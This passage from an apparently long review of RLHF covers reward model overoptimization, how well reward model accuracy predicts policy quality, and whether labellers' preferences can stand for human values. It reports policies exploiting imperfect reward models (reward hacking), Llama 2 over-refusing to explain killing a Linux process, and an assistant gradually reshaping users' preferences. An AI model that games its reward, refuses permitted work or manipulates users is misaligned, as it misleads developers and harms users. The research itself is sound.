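The reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20 and falls back to zero at 148. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of b. Lowering b to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 41 and raises the peak score to 2.24. A better reward model therefore allows more optimization before the gold score starts to fall, but the developer still has to know when to stop training.

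Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the policy moving away from the answers they trained the reward model on. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both the true score and the noise follow bell curves, and the noise has a third of the true score's variance. Each extra point of learned score brings 0.75 of a point of true score on average, so the policy improves less than it appears to but never gets worse.

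Inconsistent human preferences can't explain the fall either, because the gold model was always consistent. As with the Pong predictor, the failure is therefore not in itself evidence for the fifth view. But the gold model is also the experiment's main limitation because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

Some of their results support modularity. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both performed best at almost the same KL divergence, and the reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. A developer could apparently replace the policy with a larger one and stop training at about the same KL divergence, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

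A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It mainly kept the policy closer to its starting point, which ending training early would also have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Fresh comparisons should help more. If developers split the same distance into k rounds and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each one, the formula predicts an extra gold score of bd log k. With the first set of invented values, two rounds would raise the gold score at the original peak from 1.79 to 3.03. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming the constants stay the same from round to round, but did not test it. The prediction is consistent with the 2017 failure at Pong, where the reward predictor received no comparisons of the policy's later play.

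*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for often taking the reward model as given, without examining how far a policy can safely move given the comparisons used to train that model. A team that labels data therefore can't decide how much data is enough without knowing how hard another team will optimise the policy.

Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these results, with half the error of a simpler quadratic curve. A DPO policy can still overfit a small set of comparisons.

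### Whether a better reward model trains a better policy

Lambert and Calandra call the wider problem objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to choose actions. A robot might learn to predict the movement of leaves outside the window accurately and still fall down the stairs, because it was trained to make accurate predictions whether or not they helped it walk.

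An assistant trained with RLHF may behave badly even when the reward model predicts people's choices well, the policy earns high scores and the assistant does well on tests. Lambert and Calandra mention a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, although "kill" is the normal term for stopping a program. They argue that developers too often assume the model is improving as long as the reward is rising.

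A team that wants to borrow a reward model will probably look at its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts choices, and those choices are only a proxy for how good the assistant is.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, and the reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The scores are so close that training hardly changes the policy. A less accurate reward model that gives one good answer a much higher score can train it faster.

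One experiment treated a strong reward model as the truth and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several substitutes for it. Some substitutes had learned from pairs of the policy's own answers, and others from pairs in an existing dataset. Another kept the true reward's ranking of answers but reduced the differences between their scores.

| Reward | Variance of scores on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
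|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward worked better than the true one, though the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner in longer training. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly, and it tended to exploit them.

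The variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with early improvement in the true reward, while accuracy on the dataset had a correlation of −0.51. The second correlation is negative partly because Razin and colleagues deliberately included the squeezed reward, and they don't claim that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy together predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

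The variance of a reward model's scores depends on which answers a policy tends to write, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with publicly available reward models, finding that the best one varied with the policy. The optimiser probably matters too. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which should remove much of the disadvantage of a reward model whose scores are close together.

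Malik and colleagues built a benchmark for a larger test of accuracy, with 1,865 prompts, most of which had one correct answer and three wrong ones. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Accuracy is therefore a good guide when the set of answers is fixed, and a developer can then choose a reward model from a public ranking.

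Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The benchmark identified the weakest ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers barely helped. These had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Reward models commonly take in text and output a number, but the researchers used only those that split text into tokens in the same way as the policy, because mixing the two was complicated.

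Later experiments have mostly supported their caution. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models of a newer kind that writes out a judgement before scoring. The two had similar accuracy on benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when each trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. One copy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and following instructions, while the other collapsed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on Malik and colleagues' benchmark correlated negatively with a policy's improvement, and predicted it much less well than accuracy on prompts similar to those in training.

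A better benchmark may solve part of this problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' wishes, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the quality of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do, for both PPO and best-of-n sampling.

A reward can also stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers adjusted its estimates before training, then compared them with an answer key on 25,600 answers from a changing policy. Its average calibration error, the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The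 judge had not seen this policy's answers during its adjustment, so the result is evidence for modularity. But the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, the task had correct answers, and the more accurate reward only partly translated into a better policy.

### The parts still in use

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into imitation, learning from preferences and RLVR. Learning from preferences is mostly done with RLHF and related methods. Most of the evidence on individual parts comes from open models and academic papers because, as Lambert notes, companies keep their own use of RLHF private.

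| Part of the 2022 pipeline | Use in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Companies still buy them, and Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000; language models supply others |
| Bradley–Terry formula | Malik and colleagues use it to train reward models, and DPO keeps it in the loss |
| Separate reward model | Developers use it for reinforcement learning, to filter data and to choose among answers |
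| Value function | PPO uses one; GRPO and similar methods do not |
| Reference model and KL penalty | Both remain in the objective that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats as standard |
| Reinforcement learning | Developers use it with checks and rubrics as well as reward models |

The two models that made RLVR well known both kept something from RLHF. Tülu 3's training used DPO before RLVR. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models when teaching DeepSeek-R1 to reason, because a policy can learn to exploit them during long training, but used them in the last stage to make the model helpful and harmless. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists several sources of reward that researchers now have to evaluate, including reward models for whole answers or single steps, language models as judges,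 and a model's own certainty.

The parts can be replaced independently as far as their data formats are concerned. The same record of a prompt, two answers and a choice between them can be used to train a reward model or to train a language model directly with DPO. Algorithms that once received scores from a reward model now receive them from test programs and graders. The designers of those algorithms didn't have to plan for scoring by rubric, which is roughly the benefit Baldwin and Clark claim for modular design.

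In 2022 a single reward model contained most of what the developers had taught the system about people's preferences. Today that information may be spread across a reward model, a grader's instructions, a rubric and, after DPO, the policy itself. Although DPO merges the reward model and the policy into one network, the concepts behind them remain distinct. Rafailov and colleagues could merge the two only because earlier researchers had stated the preference model, the reward and the penalty precisely enough to do algebra with them.

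A separate reward model, where one is still used, works best with a policy from the same model family and with prompts like those in its training data. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top-ranked reward model's training recipe to train their own instead of downloading it.

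## Whether preferences can stand for human values

If developers can replace the labellers, the reward model and the optimiser, perhaps they can replace the values too. Two groups with different values, such as a convent and a comedy club, could run the same training code on comparisons from their own members, and each would get an assistant that suited it. On this account, the method is neutral because the values come from the comparison data.

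Preferences can stand for human values only if the method can learn whatever values people hold and people's choices reflect those values. Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant to help her get out of her grandmother's birthday dinner. One answer is a convincing lie about a stomach bug. The other tactfully says she is exhausted and offers to visit on Sunday. A labeller picks the stomach bug. The developers know which answer the labeller chose but may have learned very little about what the labeller thinks of lying.

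### The case for a neutral method

Leike and colleagues make the strongest claim for neutrality. Like Christiano and colleagues, they separate learning what an agent should achieve from learning how to achieve it. They call this approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and claim that with enough feedback it works equally well for any user's preferences and under any laws or social rules.

They also argue that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. Given a list of every course of events in which the agent behaves acceptably, a reward function could reward the agent only for staying on the list. An agent that maximised this reward would behave acceptably. The argument works whether someone thinks all lies are wrong and leaves the lie about the stomach bug off the list, or thinks a harmless lie is better than a hurt grandmother and keeps it on.

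But it doesn't show that anyone can learn this reward from comparisons. For that, Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, since most people can learn one another's. They also assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They consider only one agent with one user, and explicitly set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

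Some ethical views also fit the method badly. Many people think a kind message has little moral worth if the sender only wanted an inheritance, but a reward model scores the message without access to the motive. A single score can't represent the view of someone who refuses to accept any added risk of a particular wrong.

Preference-satisfaction accounts of welfare give the neutral approach some philosophical support. On these accounts, a person's life goes better the more they get what they prefer. If someone would rather spend Saturday alone than at a party, they are better off alone, however much other people enjoy parties. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports averaging people's utilities, held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. Otherwise somebody else has to decide, and it is hard to see what would entitle a software company to do that for millions of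 users.

These are good reasons to take preferences seriously, but they don't make preferences the same as values. The account of welfare is about what is good for the person with the preference, whereas people's values include what they think they owe to others. Missing the dinner may be good for the woman and hard on her grandmother. Reluctance to impose values on people is also a moral position, even if it is widely shared.

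### Choosing against one's preferences

In Samuelson's theory, what people buy reveals what they prefer. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people sometimes choose against their preferences, and used the prisoner's dilemma to show how. Two prisoners in separate cells would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get shorter sentences if neither confessed than if both did. If they follow a code that forbids informing on a partner, both stay silent, although each would still rather confess. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they preferred silence.

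A choice may also reflect no preference, as when labellers have to pick one of two equally good answers because they cannot declare a tie.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others affects what people do. People act from sympathy when they help a stranger because the stranger's suffering upsets them, and from commitment when they help because they think the suffering is wrong, whether or not it upsets them. In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Peter and Schmid say that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing these two motives from narrow self-interest.

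In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, while still wanting the large one. The reply would be fair if he would have taken it out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large apple.

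Sen (1993) later extended the objection to the idea of consistent choice. *Internal Consistency of Choice* argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's aims, values or norms. For instance, a dinner guest who considers it rude to take the last apple declines when there is one in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. Her choices make sense given that norm, but they violate Luce's rule, under which the odds of taking an apple over nothing should not depend on what else is in the bowl.

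Sen's objections weaken the claim that choices measure welfare more than the claim that they express values. A labeller who picks the honest message out of commitment has told the developers about a value, even if they would have enjoyed another message more. But another labeller may pick the same message because it is better written, and a third because the instructions put honesty first, and the reward model learns from identical records of all three choices.

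### Preferences about preferences

Hirschman separated tastes from values using the idea that people have preferences about their own preferences. A preference for apples over pears is a taste, because there is nothing to argue about. Once people start to argue about a preference, with others or with themselves, he says it has become a value. The labeller who chose the stomach bug might wish they were someone who would have chosen the honest message, and that wish is arguably better evidence of their values than the choice.

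Such wishes are hard to detect. Hirschman pointed out that if a smoker always says they want to quit and never does, other people will stop believing them. If a smoker has no regrets, there is no second preference to find. The convincing evidence comes from people who struggle with a habit and sometimes change it, so an observer has to follow them over time.

There is some evidence that people change in this way. *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) argues that experiments broadly support Hirschman's more complicated picture of behaviour, including preferences that change on reflection. Developers could look for such changes by having labellers discuss a pair of messages with someone who disagrees, then showing them the pair again. They could also ask labellers what kind of answer they would like to get used to receiving.

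Cserne (2019), in *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics*, weighs the advantages of simpler models against their difficulties. A developer can fit a single ranking to a labeller's choices and find out when it predicts them badly. If the developer adds a second, deeper ranking, they can explain any choice by saying that the labeller either acted on the deeper preference or gave in to the shallower one. Hirschman's distinction is therefore useful to developers only if they collect separate evidence for the deeper preference.

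### The reasons behind a choice

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, bring these objections together in a case against what they call the preferentist approach. It consists of four linked claims:

- People act roughly as though they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
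- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

The IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, repeats their observation that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences also means matching their values (IEAI, 2026).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object first that a preference contains no reasons. It records only that one option is better than another, which philosophers call a thin judgement. Concepts such as honesty, tact and cowardice are thick, because they describe an action as well as evaluating it. The missing reasons matter in new cases. Suppose a labeller prefers the honest message to the stomach bug excuse, and a man then asks the assistant to help him hide a debt from his wife. If the labeller cared about honesty, they would probably want the assistant to refuse. If they only thought the grandmother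 would see through the excuse, they might be happy with a better lie. The comparison fits both explanations, so the reward model has to choose between them using other comparisons or what it learned in pretraining.

They also argue that some values can't be measured on the same scale. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country with no political freedom. The person may be unable to say which is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If the two had equal utility, a slightly higher wage in the democratic country would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two options equal numbers, and any increase to one would make it the larger.

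Decision theorists have an argument that such gaps in a person's preferences are irrational. Suppose the person gives up a job offer in the democratic country for a place in the secure one, since neither is better. They then give that up for a worse-paid job in the democratic country, for the same reason. They have now traded a good job for a worse one in the same country. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, people can avoid this kind of exploitation without a complete ranking, by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

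Finally, expected utility theory can be used to work out how to satisfy preferences, but not which ones deserve to be satisfied. For example, a user who wants to humiliate a colleague may have preferences as consistent as anyone's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should follow the norms of its role instead of anyone's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. Labellers for a chat assistant would then judge which response a good assistant would give, instead of which one they prefer. Someone might prefer the stomach bug excuse for their own use and still say that a good assistant should suggest the honest message first.

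However, researchers would still have to find out which norms people accept, and one way is to ask people to compare two answers. The argument is therefore stronger against defining good behaviour by preferences than against using comparisons as evidence of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose to cover many topics briefly, so they do not claim a decisive argument for any of their conclusions.

### Informed preferences

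Defenders of preferences can answer many of these objections by appealing to what people would choose under better conditions. Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. The labeller who chose the stomach bug might choose differently after learning that the grandmother would rush over with soup. On this account, RLHF collects imperfect evidence of people's informed preferences, and better evidence would bring the model closer to their values.

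In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply that such corrections depend on values from outside the theory. Economists who leave out choices made under addiction, for example, have to decide what counts as addiction. Others correct for bias to get what the literature calls "laundered" preferences, which requires a standard of unbiased choice. Harsanyi himself excluded antisocial preferences such as malice. The user who wants to humiliate a colleague may know all the facts and have thought about it carefully, so the objection to satisfying that wish has to be moral.

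The reply is less convincing where a labeller has made a mistake. Developers can tell labellers that an answer recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, or correct other errors of fact and give people more time, without a theory of human flourishing or of what an ideal chooser would be like. The dispute is over cases where people know the facts and still choose something that others think is bad for them.

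There is also a mathematical obstacle to separating what people want from the mistakes they make. To allow for such mistakes, researchers often add a number, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P = e^(k·u_A) / (e^(k·u_A) + e^(k·u_B))

where u is the utility of each option and k measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If k is 1 and the stomach bug is 1.1 units better than the honest message, labellers choose it 75% of the time. If k is −1 and the stomach bug is 1.1 units worse, they also choose it 75% of the time. The second version describes people who want the honest message and systematically act against their own wishes. That is absurd, but their choices alone can't rule it out.

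Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a slow, careful decision counts as better evidence than a hurried one. This is reasonable, but the assumption comes from a view about human rationality, not from the choices people make.

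Developers must also decide which questions to ask. Edelman and colleagues argue that anyone who collects preferences needs some idea of what values are, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite and they have to choose which ones to use. To find out whether people value integrity, for example, a developer has to recognise that a choice between telling the truth and being kind is relevant. Comparisons of recipes would not help, however many the developer collected. This is a serious problem for the claim that the method is neutral given enough feedback, because more feedback does not make up for asking the wrong questions.

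### What alignment papers assume

Researchers can use preference data without believing that preferences and values are the same. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what researchers assume by annotating 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Two annotators read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

| Question | Most common answer | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
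|---|---|---:|---:|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | No | 79% | 75% |
| Does it treat values as preferences or as principles? | Preferences | 82% | 86% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | Yes | 87% | 84% |
| Does it treat values as measurable? | Yes | 90% | 89% |
| Does it say whose values it means? | No | 91% | 80% |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | Thin | 66% | 53% |
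| Does it treat values as static or dynamic? | Static | 53% | 51% |

The annotators agreed only about half the time on the last two questions and on whether a paper assumed one basic value or several, so those results mean little. They agreed much more often on the first three questions, but two annotators will often agree by chance when most papers get the same answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.22 on definitions, 0.47 on preferences and 0.37 on utility maximisation, though this measure tends to be low when the answers are so lopsided. Smart and colleagues warn that their questions do not amount to an objective survey.

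The choice of papers is a larger limitation. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers: the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, two on Anthropic's assistants and one on InstructGPT. They found 576 papers that cited these, sorted them by number of citations and kept those that were mainly about values. Such a sample will contain many papers that use RLHF, which requires preferences and a reward to maximise. Smart and colleagues concede that this makes the figure of 87% unsurprising. The figure for definitions is more informative, because researchers who use RLHF can still say what they mean by values.

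Smart and colleagues go further, arguing that optimising preferences commits researchers to believing that values are, among other things, individual, static and rational. One of their own starting papers is a counterexample, since Ouyang and colleagues optimised preferences while stating that these came from a specific group and did not represent human values more broadly. Smart and colleagues also treat a sentence where Leike and colleagues claim neutrality as a sign that the field assumes values are universal. This seems unfair, since Leike and colleagues say in that sentence that values may differ, and in the same passage they raise the question of whose preferences should count.

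McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check with a different sample in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They searched a database of computer science publications up to November 2023 and reviewed 172 papers. Although they looked for papers that tried to define value alignment, they found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Their sample did not depend on citations of RLHF papers, so the lack of clear definitions probably isn't limited to RLHF. But defining value alignment is not quite the same as defining values, and only one person coded the papers.

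The confusion may also be fairly recent. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 that used human feedback to train language systems, and none aimed to align a system with human values. They had narrower goals, such as translations that kept the author's style. Among 50 later papers on large language models, some aimed at socially desirable text and others at better performance, and goals such as "helpful, honest and harmless" made the two hard to tell apart.

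This complicates the fifth view. At least in work on language, researchers seem to have made modest claims about preferences at first and described their work in terms of values only later. They may have blurred the distinction between the two, which earlier work had little reason to do.

### Richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, then weighs the values against each other where they can, and finally decides. In the grandmother example, the honest message does better on honesty and the message about a stomach bug does better on avoiding an argument. Such a model could show that a user has no settled way to weigh these values, and the assistant could offer both messages. A rubric also scores each criterion separately, but it then adds the scores using fixed weights, so it always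 produces a winner or an exact tie.

Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values to hold. Grammar similarly restricts how sentences are formed without prescribing what to say. Such a model should distinguish a lasting commitment from a passing urge and record how one value supports another. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than just the longest possible life.

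They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations. It would also require somebody to decide what counts as a value. A man who spends every evening at a poker table might call it a compulsion, a hobby or the centre of his social life. A model that classed his poker as an addiction would rest on a disputable judgement, as does a reward model that counts every evening as a preference for poker. With the richer model, however, he could see the classification and dispute it.

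### Preferences that change through use

Both approaches can still treat values as existing before anyone measures them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly by acting on them and by using technology. They describe four layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values, all of which can change.

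Asking about a preference can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two figures meant the same thing. Making a choice can also change what people like, especially if they had no strong preference before. Comparisons may therefore create some of the preferences that developers think they are recording.

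An assistant that people use every day has many more opportunities to do this. Suppose it writes the woman a plausible excuse whenever she asks. After a year, she and many other users find such excuses normal. When the developers collect new comparisons, people choose the excuses more often than before. The reward model correctly predicts these choices, and the developers conclude that the assistant has improved, even though it has gradually changed the preferences they use to judge it.

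Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem in which people's preferences are part of the system being controlled. They aim to keep changes in those preferences within acceptable limits. For example, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the AI should not manipulate people. Their approach returns to a form of control theory in which the target moves in response to the controller.

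The framework identifies a real problem that developers can't detect from a fixed set of comparisons. But developers would have to decide which changes to allow, and they can't use the comparisons to decide that either. A user might sincerely endorse their new attitude to excuses because the assistant had changed it. Trying to prevent all influence would not help, because an assistant that always suggested the honest message would influence people too.

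### Values written as text

Developers have also begun to write down how their models should behave. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text". Their examples include Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company intends its models to behave.

Written principles for model behaviour have so far mostly guided the collection of preference data rather than replaced it. Constitutional AI replaced people's judgements about harm with written principles, but a language model still used those principles to choose between pairs of answers. OpenAI intended the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, as guidance for the researchers and labellers who produce data for RLHF. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of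 possible answers.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a method from December 2024, comes closer to replacing the comparisons. It trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason from them before answering. A second model with access to the rules scores the results. People don't have to compare the answers, but training still uses a reward.

A written rule can set a standard that people's choices would not produce. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless. If most labellers accept such lies, a reward model fitted to their choices will not penalize them. The developers chose this rule and wrote it down, so anyone who disagrees with it can quote it and say why, whereas nobody could find the corresponding decision by reading 64,832 comparisons.

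But a text also needs interpretation. The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts, and the lie about the stomach bug would be the woman's. To decide whether to write the message, the model has to rely on the text's guidance on harm to others and respect for a user's choices, and these may conflict.

Edelman and colleagues object that text of this kind lacks the structure to make such reasoning reliable. They warn of moderation systems that ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, and of developers who keep patching vague principles as they fail in new situations. A developer can respond by adding examples to the text or by asking people to compare answers in difficult cases. These comparisons show how people apply a principle that somebody has already chosen. Collecting them is a narrower task than discovering people's values from scratch.
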